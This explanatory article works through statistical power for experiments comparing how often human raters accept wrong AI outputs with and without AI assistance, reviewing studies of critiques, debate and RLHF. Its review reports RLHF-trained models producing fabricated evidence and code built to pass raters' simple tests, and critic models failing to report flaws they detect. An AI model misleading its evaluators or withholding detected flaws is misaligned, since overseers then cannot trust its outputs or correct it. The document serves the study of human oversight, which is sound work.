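# Statistical power and rater variation in comparing trends in false acceptance and AI assistance

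## What are the two trends, and when do they diverge?

Companies that build AI language models pay people to judge the models' outputs. Some of these judgments measure how good a model is, and others are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that pushes a model toward outputs people approve. Both uses depend on people noticing when an output is wrong, and two trends affect whether they will keep noticing. As models become more capable, or train longer on human approval, their mistakes may get harder to spot, so that raters accept more of them. AI systems can also help raters look for mistakes, and that help may improve too. Testing whether the first trend outpaces the second requires comparing rates of change, and an experimenter has to decide how many people to hire, how many outputs to show them and how many versions of a model to test.

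In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a reading passage was right. The passage was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and these raters also saw the answer a model had chosen, with its argument for that choice. Programmers had ten minutes to judge whether a model's program was correct. Three minutes is too short to read such a passage properly, so a rater relies on the argument and will sometimes accept a wrong answer that is argued well.

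Now suppose the screen also shows a critique, a short note in which an AI points out that a quotation in the argument does not appear in the passage. The rater may then reject an answer they would otherwise have accepted. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave raters this kind of help with summaries of texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

To see a trend, a researcher repeats both sittings, with and without the critique, on outputs from weaker and stronger models. The assisted judgment has to come from a different rater, or from the same rater on different passages, because people may judge a question better the second time they see it. Wen and colleagues showed each question to each evaluator only once for this reason.

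### The quantities

The *policy* is the AI model whose outputs the raters judge, and a *checkpoint* is one saved version of it. Each checkpoint has a *policy strength*, which measures how capable or how heavily trained it is, from 0 for the weakest checkpoint in the experiment to 1 for the strongest. The experiment has two conditions, or *arms*: rating with AI assistance and rating without it.

Scoring the raters requires a trusted verdict on each output, called the *gold label*. For the reading passages, three to five people without time limits had determined the correct answers. For the programs, the gold label depended on whether the code passed all of the prepared tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Gold labels can be wrong, and if a correct output is wrongly labeled incorrect, a rater who accepts it appears to have made a mistake. The labels therefore have to be about as reliable for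 the strongest checkpoint as for the weakest, or errors in the labels will produce a trend.

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct:

false acceptance rate = (wrong outputs that raters judge correct) ÷ (all wrong outputs that raters judge)

Many papers call the false acceptance rate the "false positive rate". It is calculated only from judgments of incorrect outputs, so if a checkpoint is right 70% of the time and raters see 100 of its outputs, only about 30 of those judgments count. A stronger checkpoint makes fewer mistakes, and the ones it still makes tend to be on harder questions, where raters might struggle whichever model had answered. Wen and colleagues dealt with this by computing the rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF.

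The *assistance benefit* is the unassisted false acceptance rate minus the assisted rate at the same policy strength. If raters accept 40% of wrong outputs without assistance and 30% with a critique, the benefit is 0.10. It can be negative, since a critique may support a wrong answer. The *slope* of any of these quantities is its change from the weakest checkpoint to the strongest, assuming the change is linear.

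A rater who accepts a wrong output now holds a false belief, but this doesn't show that the model was trying to mislead them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to bring something about, and distinguish it from merely being incorrect. Their example of deception without strategy is the stick insect, whose body fools predators whatever the insect does. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the result looks like deceit, even though the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. False acceptance is even weaker evidence of an attempt to deceive than outputs that look deceitful,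 because it depends on the rater as much as on the output and also goes up when raters are tired or careless.

### Divergence and the assisted slope

Write U for the unassisted false acceptance rate, A for the assisted one and B for the benefit. At every policy strength, B = U − A. The same subtraction holds for changes between the weakest and the strongest checkpoint, so

slope of B = slope of U − slope of A

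and, after moving terms across,

slope of U − slope of B = slope of A.

*Divergence* means that false acceptance without assistance rises faster with policy strength than the assistance benefit does. The left-hand side of the last line is then positive, so the right-hand side must be too. The unassisted rate occurs in both U and B and cancels, so the comparison depends only on the assisted arm. The trends diverge exactly when raters with assistance accept more of the wrong outputs of a strong policy than of a weak one.

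The following figures serve as a running example.

| | Weakest checkpoint | Strongest checkpoint | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted false acceptance | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Assisted false acceptance | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Assistance benefit | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |

The unassisted rise of 0.20 is based on data from Wen and colleagues, who measured rises of about 20 percentage points after RLHF. The assisted figures are assumptions. Under them, the benefit of assistance doubles, from 0.10 at the weakest checkpoint to 0.20 at the strongest. The share of false acceptances that the critic prevents also grows, from a quarter (0.10 out of 0.40) to a third (0.20 out of 0.60). But the benefit grows by 0.10 less than unassisted false acceptance does, so raters with the critic accept 30 of every 100 wrong outputs from the weakest checkpoint and 40 of every 100 from the strongest. To keep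 pace, the benefit would have had to triple to 0.30.

The same assisted slope can arise even when the policy's errors become no harder to detect. Suppose unassisted false acceptance stays at 0.40 while the benefit of assistance shrinks from 0.10 to zero. Assisted false acceptance again rises from 0.30 to 0.40, which is divergence by the definition, but here the cause is that the critic has stopped helping. The remedy would be a better critic. In the running example, the critic is already improving, but the errors are getting harder to detect faster than the critic improves. An experiment with only an assisted arm could detect divergence in both cases but couldn't distinguish them, which is the main reason to keep the unassisted arm.

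A researcher can use one fixed critic for all checkpoints or have each checkpoint critique its own outputs, in which case the critic and policy improve together. The algebra is the same for both designs, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same benefit slope.

### When the identity breaks

The identity is exact if all the rates are plain probabilities and both arms judge the same wrong outputs, or random draws from the same pool, at the same checkpoints, with raters from the same population. Many regression models work in log-odds instead, where the benefit is a different quantity. The two arms should also run at the same time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran several waves of experiments with one pool of raters. Unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third as the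 raters gained practice, and the form of assistance that had helped earlier no longer produced a significant gain. Comparing an unassisted arm from the first wave with an assisted arm from the third would have wrongly attributed the raters' own improvement to the assistant.

More commonly, the identity fails because a study measures the benefit as something other than a fall in false acceptance. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, then checked how often other raters found it. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time without AI critiques and 45% of the time with them. This 18-point gain is not an assistance benefit in the sense above, because a rater can miss the planted flaw but reject the summary for another fault, or find the flaw but accept the summary because the flaw seems minor. The same raters also wrote more valid critiques per summary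 with assistance (0.96, against 0.62 without), but subtracting a slope in critiques per summary from a slope in the share of wrong outputs accepted would not be meaningful.

Overall accuracy is a subtler case, since it does contain the benefit, mixed with something else. If w is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

gain in accuracy = w × (assistance benefit) + (1 − w) × (fall in false rejections)

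where a false rejection is a correct output that a rater judges wrong. The two terms can cancel. With a quarter of outputs wrong, a benefit of 0.10 adds 2.5 points to accuracy, and all of it disappears if assistance also makes raters reject an extra 3.3% of the correct outputs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants questions on which a model's own answer was right three times in four. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This brought no significant improvement in overall accuracy, yet an exploratory analysis found that these participants did better on the questions where the model was wrong.

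The opposite pattern also occurs. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two leading answers raised accuracy well above the baseline where the model was right and made no meaningful difference where it was wrong. When the model's suggestion was incorrect, 61% of participants adopted it. Such an accuracy gain contains little or no assistance benefit. Jain and colleagues, who sorted their results by whether the assistant's verdict was right rather than whether the output being judged was right, also found offsetting effects. Showing the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together improved ratings where the verdict was correct and worsened them where it was wrong, with no significant change overall.

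Accuracy has a second problem as a measure of trends, because w changes with policy strength. In the running example, the benefit doubles from 0.10 at the weakest checkpoint to 0.20 at the strongest. If half the weakest checkpoint's outputs are wrong but only a fifth of the strongest's, and assistance has no effect on false rejections, the gain in accuracy falls from 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 to 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. A researcher who tracked accuracy would wrongly conclude that assistance was becoming less helpful.

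### Three questions and a small experiment

The slope of U determines whether unassisted false acceptance rises with policy strength, the slope of B determines whether the assistance benefit changes with policy strength, and the slope of A determines whether false acceptance outpaces the benefit. A nonzero slope of B is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor (here assistance) depends on another (here policy strength). These three questions are easy to confuse, and an experiment can be large enough to answer one but far too small to answer another. The calculations for a small experiment show why.

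Suppose raters judge 100 wrong outputs at the weakest checkpoint and 100 at the strongest, in each of the two arms, for 400 judgments in all. If the true assisted rate at the weakest checkpoint is 0.30, raters might accept 26 of the 100 outputs in one batch and 35 in another. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance variation. For a rate p from n judgments it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.046 for a rate of 0.30 and 0.049 for a rate of 0.40. A slope is the difference between two such rates. When their errors are independent, the squared standard errors add, so the assisted slope has a standard error of √(0.046² + 0.049²) = 0.067. That is two-thirds of the true slope of 0.10. This calculation assumes that all judgments are independent. Real judgments share raters, questions and checkpoints, so the true standard error is usually larger.

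A *significance test* starts from the null hypothesis, here that the true slope is zero. The *P value* is the probability, under that hypothesis, of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if P is 0.05 or less, which happens when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In this experiment, that means an estimated assisted slope of 0.13 or more. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 ways in which people misread such results, and two of them matter here. The P value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model, so it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. And a nonsignificant result does not show that there is no effect, since noise in a small study can hide even a large one.

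*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With a true assisted slope of 0.10, a standard error of 0.067 and a threshold of 0.13, the estimate exceeds the threshold about 32% of the time, so about two in three such experiments would miss a real divergence. Power depends strongly on sample size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people gives over 80% power to detect the preference, and a sample of 25 gives about 30%. For designs too complex for a formula, the paper recommends simulating thousands of datasets with the assumed effect, running the planned test on each, and counting how often the result is significant.

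Planners often turn the calculation around, fix the power (usually at 80%) and solve for the effect. J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, defines the *minimum detectable effect* as the smallest effect that a study can detect at a given power, significance level and sample size. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the working formula, which amounts to 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the 1.96 that an estimate needs to reach significance plus another 0.84, the margin that puts 80% of estimates over the line. For slopes, the corresponding figure is the *minimum detectable slope*, and in the small experiment it is 2.8 × 0.067 = 0.19 for the assisted arm, nearly twice the slope that the running example assumes. (Divergence concerns a rise only, and Greenland and colleagues consider a one-sided test appropriate for such questions. That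 lowers the multiplier to about 2.5 and the minimum detectable slope to 0.17, still too high.)

| Question | Slope tested | True value | Standard error | Power | Minimum detectable slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does false acceptance rise? | Unassisted | 0.20 | 0.069 | 82% | 0.19 |
| Does the benefit change? | Benefit | 0.10 | 0.096 | 18% | 0.27 |
| Does false acceptance outpace the benefit? | Assisted | 0.10 | 0.067 | 32% | 0.19 |

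So 400 judgments are enough to show that raters on their own get worse, but far too few for the other two questions. Power is lowest for the trend in benefit because its slope depends on all four rates and includes the noise in each. Power is specific to each test. For example, Recchia and colleagues planned for 192 participants because that gave 85% power to detect a small difference between assisted participants and the model alone. They had not planned the sample size around their contrast on questions where the model was wrong, which used one question per participant.

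Finding that one trend is statistically significant and the other is not doesn't show that the two differ. That requires a direct test of the difference. *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives an example in which one experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant, and another estimates 10 with a standard error of 10, which is not. The difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is not significant. The same problem arises in the table if the estimates equal the true values. The unassisted rise in false acceptance is then significant (P = 0.004) and the change in the benefit of assistance is not (P = 0.30), but the direct test of whether the first outpaced the second is the one on the assisted slope, which gives P = 0.14.

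The running example has an advantage over Gelman's, in which the two experiments are independent and the variances of their estimates add. The unassisted rise and the benefit both use the same unassisted judgments, so the shared errors cancel in their difference, just as the rates do in the identity. The standard error of that difference is therefore 0.067. A researcher who treated the two estimates as independent would get 0.119 and plan for about three times as many judgments as necessary.

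Significant findings from underpowered experiments also tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes get its direction wrong, as Card and colleagues explain. In the small experiment, an estimated assisted slope must be at least 0.13 to be significant, so every significant rise will overstate the true slope of 0.10 by at least 30%. Greenland and colleagues point out that even when two studies each have 80% power, there is about one chance in three that only one will be significant, and readers will think the two conflict. With the small experiment's 32% power, two teams studying the same real divergence would disagree in this way 44% of the time, both miss it 46% of the time, and both find it only 10% of the time.

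## What have studies with human raters measured so far?

Many real experiments are about as small as the one just described, which had 100 wrong outputs in each arm at each checkpoint. Five papers from 2022 to 2026 come close to testing for divergence with human raters. One measured how false acceptance changes when a policy goes through RLHF. The other four measured how much AI help improves people's judgments, and each used material of a single strength.

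### How much does false acceptance rise?

The evidence for a rise comes from Wen and colleagues. In 2024 they used RLHF to further train two language models, both small for the time, one to answer the reading questions and the other to write the programs. RLHF needs a reward, a score that training pushes up, and they tried three. For the reading questions, one reward imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments from the same task, and another imitated the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For the programs, the model earned a reward by passing the two simplest prepared tests. In a pilot, programmers had mostly checked code by writing two or three simple tests of their own, so this reward stood in for their approval.

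| Task and reward | False acceptance before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise (points) | Raters whose error rate rose | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 71% | 0.003 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 76% | 0.003 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 90% | 0.049 |

The last two columns concern each rater's overall error rate, which also includes correct outputs that the rater rejected.

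Fewer than half of the 250 questions in each dataset count toward false acceptance. Wen and colleagues drew 200 questions on which the policies before and after RLHF were both right or both wrong, in equal numbers, and 50 on which only one was right. Both policies were therefore wrong on about 100 questions. The human study took 150 hours, enough for roughly one verdict on each output at three minutes per passage and about nine per program. So each percentage is probably based on about 100 verdicts, and each rise has a standard error of about 7 points if the verdicts are independent. Even the smallest rise, 18 points for the programs, is 2.7 standard errors from zero, but its size is much less certain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 5 to 32 points.

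The table also shows that the measured rate can differ for the same policy. Both reading comparisons start from the same model, but its false acceptance rate is 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The two pairs of policies got different questions wrong, so the rates cover different sets of questions. A gap of about 6 points is also well within chance for samples of this size. If the assisted and unassisted arms of an experiment used different questions, a researcher could easily mistake such a gap for a benefit of assistance.

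Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters were behind the rise. They compared each rater's error rate before and after RLHF using a paired t-test, which asks whether the average change per rater differs from zero. In each of the three comparisons, most raters got worse. But each of the 35 readers judged only about seven outputs per policy in a comparison, and only about three of those count toward false acceptance. That is too few to estimate each person's false acceptance rate meaningfully, which may be why the test used all errors. The ten programmers judged about 25 programs each per policy. Nine of them got worse, but the P value is only just below 5% because there were few programmers and their changes varied.

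Carelessness doesn't explain the rise either. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The readers used their full three minutes for both policies, so their times can't show a difference in effort. The outputs themselves changed. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test that a rater wrote. Afterward, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, and their code was harder to follow. On the reading questions, the untrained policy's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the error. The trained policy's arguments were more consistent, and its fabricated evidence was more convincing.

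These rates depend on how the researchers selected raters and how they defined acceptance. They hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then kept 35 and 10 after a training round, dropping readers who agreed blindly with the model's arguments and programmers who cheated or were careless. A less selected group would probably accept more wrong outputs. Raters stated their confidence that an output was correct in steps of 25%, and only answers above 50% counted as acceptance, so an unsure rater counted as rejecting the output.

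In this study, a stronger policy is one trained for approval. RLHF raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 points but barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. On 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues also tested policies rewarded for true correctness, and false acceptance rose much less. The steep rise therefore applies to policies trained on an imperfect stand-in for human approval, and it is a poor guide to what happens when a model simply becomes more capable.

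### What does help achieve at one policy strength?

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of people with and without an AI critic. They gave each misleading summary to two people with no time limit, one who saw eight critiques from the team's best model and one who saw none. People found 27% of the planted flaws without help and 45% with it. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, which is what some 80 to 100 independent verdicts would give. The 18-point difference therefore has a standard error of about 7 points and is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Because people wrote the misleading summaries, the result can't be placed on a scale of policy strength.

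The same experiment also included summaries written by the model. People found something to criticize in 54% of them without help and in 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Acceptance appears to have fallen substantially, but the summaries had no gold labels, so some of the additional criticism may have been unfair. Results from the misleading summaries offer some reassurance. The writers of those summaries judged the critiques that other people had submitted, and considered 73% of the critiques written without help valid, compared with 71% of those written with it.

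Recchia and colleagues had gold labels. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and the model was wrong on one of them. Only 192 of the 768 answers therefore gave participants an error to catch. About 96 of those came from people who had read the model's arguments for both answers, and about 96 from people who had not. All participants could question the model in a chat. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. On the question the model got wrong, 72 of the 192 participants answered correctly, so about 62% failed to correct its error.

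The advantage of reading both arguments on those questions had a P value below 0.001, which for two groups of 96 requires a difference of roughly 23 percentage points. But Recchia and colleagues found this advantage in an exploratory analysis, which can turn up a difference by chance. Chatting also made it less clear what participants were judging, because the model's answer could change. In 20 of the 72 cases where participants overcame a wrong recorded answer, the model had switched to arguing for the right one during the conversation. An experiment on false acceptance avoids this problem if raters judge fixed outputs.

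The second study used fixed outputs and collected far more verdicts. Its 106 participants each worked through 48 questions and could search the web for about 20 minutes per question. Everyone saw the model's written answer, and half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, and the list made no significant difference where the model was wrong. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because a list of research questions is a different kind of help from two opposing arguments. The list was also not very good, as experts thought that only about 40% of its questions would lead a layperson somewhere useful. After searching the web, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Ten other people who searched without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time.

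About 1,270 of the verdicts in that study concerned wrong answers, more than ten times as many as any of the percentages from Wen and colleagues is based on. But those verdicts covered only 12 questions, a quarter of the study's 48. If one of the 12 wrong answers was unusually persuasive, it affected the verdicts of everyone who judged it.

Another form of help is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotes were genuine. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", where a single copy of the model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. They recruited 30 judges, kept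 21 and collected 953 verdicts in the final test phase. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a consultant and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debate's advantage over consultancy was significant both when judges only read a transcript (P = 0.001) and when they could also question the models (P = 0.048).

In consultancy, as in unassisted rating, the judge hears a case for one answer and decides whether to believe it. Khan and colleagues report that consultants who argued for wrong answers caused much of the low accuracy. Half of all consultants argued for a wrong answer, and 22% of all verdicts were mistaken, so judges accepted at most 44% of the wrong answers, even if those consultants caused every mistake. Debate has no equivalent rate, because a judge who hears both sides isn't accepting or rejecting a single output.

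*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with more recent models and without a hidden text. Judges chose between two statements about a development that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules or supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The 507 judges were divided among five conditions, and the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one of them. Those percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The P value was 0.028 after correction for multiple tests.

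That gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made them guess again would have moved them back toward 50%. In two other conditions, people also read a debate and judged it alone before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 points (52% to 63%) in one and 4 points (50% to 54%) in the other, but neither gain was significant after correction. The average gain over the three conditions is about 10 points, weighted by the numbers of judges that the percentages imply. Carro and colleagues also note that an earlier debate experiment, by Rahman and colleagues (2025), produced smaller gains in people who started with higher accuracy.

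With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, but, as in Gelman's example, showing that the two differ requires a direct test. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference of about 9 points with a standard error of nearly 8. Comparing the changes in accuracy would be fairer because the starting points differed, and it would favor debate more strongly.

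These gains don't all estimate the same benefit of assistance, because each experiment compared help with something different. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people without the critic had no AI at all. Recchia and colleagues let their control groups question the model or read its answer. In the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, some judges faced a consultant who was wrong half the time, and Carro and colleagues compared people with their own first guesses. A consultant with an assigned answer is a weaker baseline than one who argues for the model's own answer, which is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than this stronger baseline.

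### What happens over several strengths?

Some benefits may shrink as policies improve. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who chatted for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, which happens less often with a stronger model.

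Saunders and colleagues found more reason for optimism when they compared five models of increasing capability. They measured capability by how well each model predicted human-written answers after training, which is one practical way to measure policy strength. Each model wrote summaries and then criticized its own. People found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15% of the summaries from the weakest models and in over 30% of those from the best. Yet they also rated the stronger models' critiques as helpful more often. The researchers concluded that the ability to critique was improving faster than the summaries were becoming hard to fault.

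If the same were true of false acceptance, the trends would not diverge, but the five-model comparison measured neither trend directly. Without gold labels, a summary that nobody criticizes may be good or may have flaws that raters missed, so the rise from 15% to 30% combines better summaries with flaws that are harder to spot. The helpfulness ratings record whether people who have read a critique think it makes a fair point. They don't show whether those people would have missed the flaw on their own, or whether the critique would have led them to reject the summary. The researchers used only their best model to test whether critiques help people find flaws.

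Saunders and colleagues cautioned that the trend was less consistent on artificial tasks, such as addition and alphabetizing words, and that they didn't know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues found that false acceptance rose steeply after that kind of training. The models also picked the better of two summaries more accurately when they were asked only whether each had a flaw than when the choice depended on their written critiques. This gap did not narrow in larger models, so critics of any strength may fail to report some of the flaws they detect.

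Khan and colleagues covered a wider range of strengths, but with language models as judges. They built 20 debaters from four models. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write several versions of an argument and let another model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. The judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did, because the extra persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong answer. If consultancy is treated as the unassisted arm and debate as the assisted one, mistakes increase with persuasiveness in the unassisted arm and decrease in the assisted arm, which is the opposite of divergence.

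The human judges in the final test phase saw only one of these strengths, GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 arguments. It is doubtful whether the slopes from AI judges apply to people. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges and 507 from people, and the two groups responded differently. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not quite significant. The researchers suggest that these models had little to gain because they already had many of the facts, whereas the AI judges of Khan and colleagues had no access to the hidden story. Experiments with AI judges also differ in the slopes they find. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues found that judges did about equally well against weaker and stronger debaters.

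Even if the tasks matched, subtracting the 18-point gain found by Saunders and colleagues from the rise in false acceptance found by Wen and colleagues would not show how false acceptance changes with assistance. The gain was measured at one strength, while the rise is a change between strengths. The benefit of assistance could double by the next checkpoint or disappear. None of the five papers measured assisted false acceptance with human raters at two or more strengths.

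| Study | Human raters | Policy strengths that people judged | What their answers measured | Both trends, several checkpoints, same raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022, planted flaws | Contractors | None (people wrote the flaws) | Effect of a critic on finding flaws | No, one critic and no policy |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022, model comparison | Contractors | 5 | Summaries without criticism; helpfulness of critiques | No, indirect measures of both trends |
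| Wen and colleagues, 2024 | 35 readers, 10 programmers | 2 | Rise in unassisted false acceptance | No, no assisted arm |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024, final test phase | 21 | 1 | Accuracy with debate and with a consultant | No, only AI judges saw a range of strengths |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025, first study | 192 | 1 | Effect of reading arguments for both answers | No, one strength |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025, second study | 106 | 1 | Effect of AI research questions | No, one strength |
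| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 507 | 1 | Accuracy before and after a debate or consultancy | No, one strength |

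## How many judgments does it take to tell two slopes apart?

An experiment that measured assisted false acceptance at two or more strengths would fill the gap those papers leave. The number of judgments it needs depends mainly on which slope the experimenter wants to detect and how small that slope might be. The calculations below treat judgments as independent, as if each came from a new rater looking at a new output. In practice, each rater judges many outputs and checkpoints scatter around any trend line, so the totals are minimums.

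### The standard error of a slope

Suppose raters in one arm judge n wrong outputs at each of K checkpoints. Every checkpoint then has its own false acceptance rate, and the slope is that of the straight line that fits these rates best. Write x for a checkpoint's policy strength and x̄ for the average strength. The usual least-squares formula is

slope = [sum of (x − x̄) × rate] ÷ Sxx, where Sxx = sum of (x − x̄)²

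So the slope is a weighted sum of the rates, and a checkpoint has more weight the farther it lies from the middle of the range. Each rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When the variances add up, the weights enter squared and one Sxx cancels, which leaves

standard error of the slope = √[p(1 − p) ÷ (n × Sxx)]

If the checkpoints are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, neighbors are 1/(K − 1) apart and

Sxx = K(K + 1) ÷ [12(K − 1)]

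This is 0.5 for two checkpoints, 0.5 for three and 0.625 for five. With two checkpoints the standard error is √[2p(1 − p)/n], the same as adding the squared errors of two rates, which is how the small experiment with 100 wrong outputs per cell arrived at 0.067. (A *cell* is one arm at one checkpoint.)

The formula uses a single p although the rate changes along the slope. A planner can safely use p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25. The product is still 0.24 at a rate of 0.40 or 0.60 and 0.21 at 0.30. For the assisted slope in the running example, the true rates of 0.30 and 0.40 would give 706 judgments, and p = 0.5 gives 784. The extra 78 judgments are worth collecting because nobody knows the assisted rates in advance.

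### From standard error to sample size

For 80% power, the true slope must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Setting the standard error to slope/2.8 and solving for n gives

n = p(1 − p) × (2.8 ÷ slope)² ÷ Sxx

For an assisted slope of 0.10 and two checkpoints, n = 0.25 × 784 ÷ 0.5 = 392. The experiment needs 392 wrong outputs at each checkpoint, or 784 in all.

The change in the assistance benefit is a difference between two slopes, one from each arm. Their variances add, so the squared standard error doubles and each cell needs 784 judgments. There are now four cells, for a total of 3,136.

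Because the question involves two trends, a third plan might measure them separately. One team measures the slope of unassisted false acceptance, another measures the slope of the benefit on fresh data, and the second slope is subtracted from the first. The result estimates the same quantity as the assisted slope, but it combines the noise of six rates, two from the first team and four from the second. Each cell needs 1,176 judgments, for a total of 7,056, nine times as many as the direct test needs.

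With two checkpoints and an effect of 0.10, each of the three totals is 196 times the square of the number of cells (2, 4 or 6). The number of cells is squared because each additional cell requires its own judgments and also adds noise, so every other cell requires more judgments to offset that noise.

The hours in the table include only time spent on wrong outputs and are based on the time limits from Wen and colleagues (3 minutes for a reading passage and 10 minutes for a program).

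| Effect to detect | Checkpoints | Judgments per cell | Total judgments | Hours at 3 minutes | Hours at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted slope of 0.20 | 2 | 98 | 196 | 10 | 33 |
| Assisted slope of 0.10 | 2 | 392 | 784 | 39 | 131 |
| Assisted slope of 0.10 | 5 | 314 | 1,568 | 78 | 261 |
| Change in benefit of 0.10 | 2 | 784 | 3,136 | 157 | 523 |
| Change in benefit of 0.10 | 5 | 627 | 6,272 | 314 | 1,045 |
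| Difference of 0.10 from separate samples | 2 | 1,176 | 7,056 | 353 | 1,176 |
| Change in benefit of 0.05 | 2 | 3,136 | 12,544 | 627 | 2,091 |

(Judgments per cell are rounded.)

The slope is squared in the formula, so halving it quadruples the number of judgments required. An assisted slope of 0.05 requires 3,136 judgments, and one of 0.01 requires 78,400. Evaluators of machine translation have the same difficulty. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, calculated that detecting a one-point difference between two translation systems on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments. That figure assumes a perfect rater, who gives every sentence the score it deserves. The remaining noise arises because every system translates some sentences better than others.

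An experimenter who only wants to know whether the trends diverge could run the assisted arm alone, with 784 judgments. Adding the smallest useful unassisted arm, 98 judgments at each checkpoint, brings the total to 980, or 49 hours at 3 minutes each. This design has 80% power to detect the unassisted rise of 0.20 and the same power to detect the assisted rise of 0.10. Because the arms are independent, the chance of detecting both is 64%. The power to detect the change in benefit is only 24%. The experiment could therefore establish that errors are getting harder to spot and that help isn't keeping up, but it probably wouldn't show whether the help is improving.

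### Where on the scale to spend them

Five evenly spaced checkpoints take twice as many judgments as two because most of the added judgments fall where they have little weight. With three checkpoints, the middle one's rate has no effect on the fitted slope, since x − x̄ is zero there. A footnote on the research-methods blog Data Colada makes this point about a psychology experiment with three groups of 30, whose power to detect a linear trend is practically the same as that of a comparison between the two outer groups.

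List, Sadoff and Wagner (2010), in *So you want to run an experiment, now what?*, derive the general rule for economists. The variance of an estimated effect is inversely proportional to the variance of the treatment, which here is policy strength. The treatment variance is 1/4 with half of the judgments at each end of the scale and 1/8 with five evenly spaced checkpoints. It approaches 1/12 as more checkpoints are added, so an even spread never requires more than three times as many judgments as two checkpoints. They recommend using only the endpoints when there are strong reasons to expect a straight line. For a curve with one bend, they recommend putting half of the sample at the midpoint and a quarter at each end, which in the running example also takes 1,568 judgments to detect the assisted slope.

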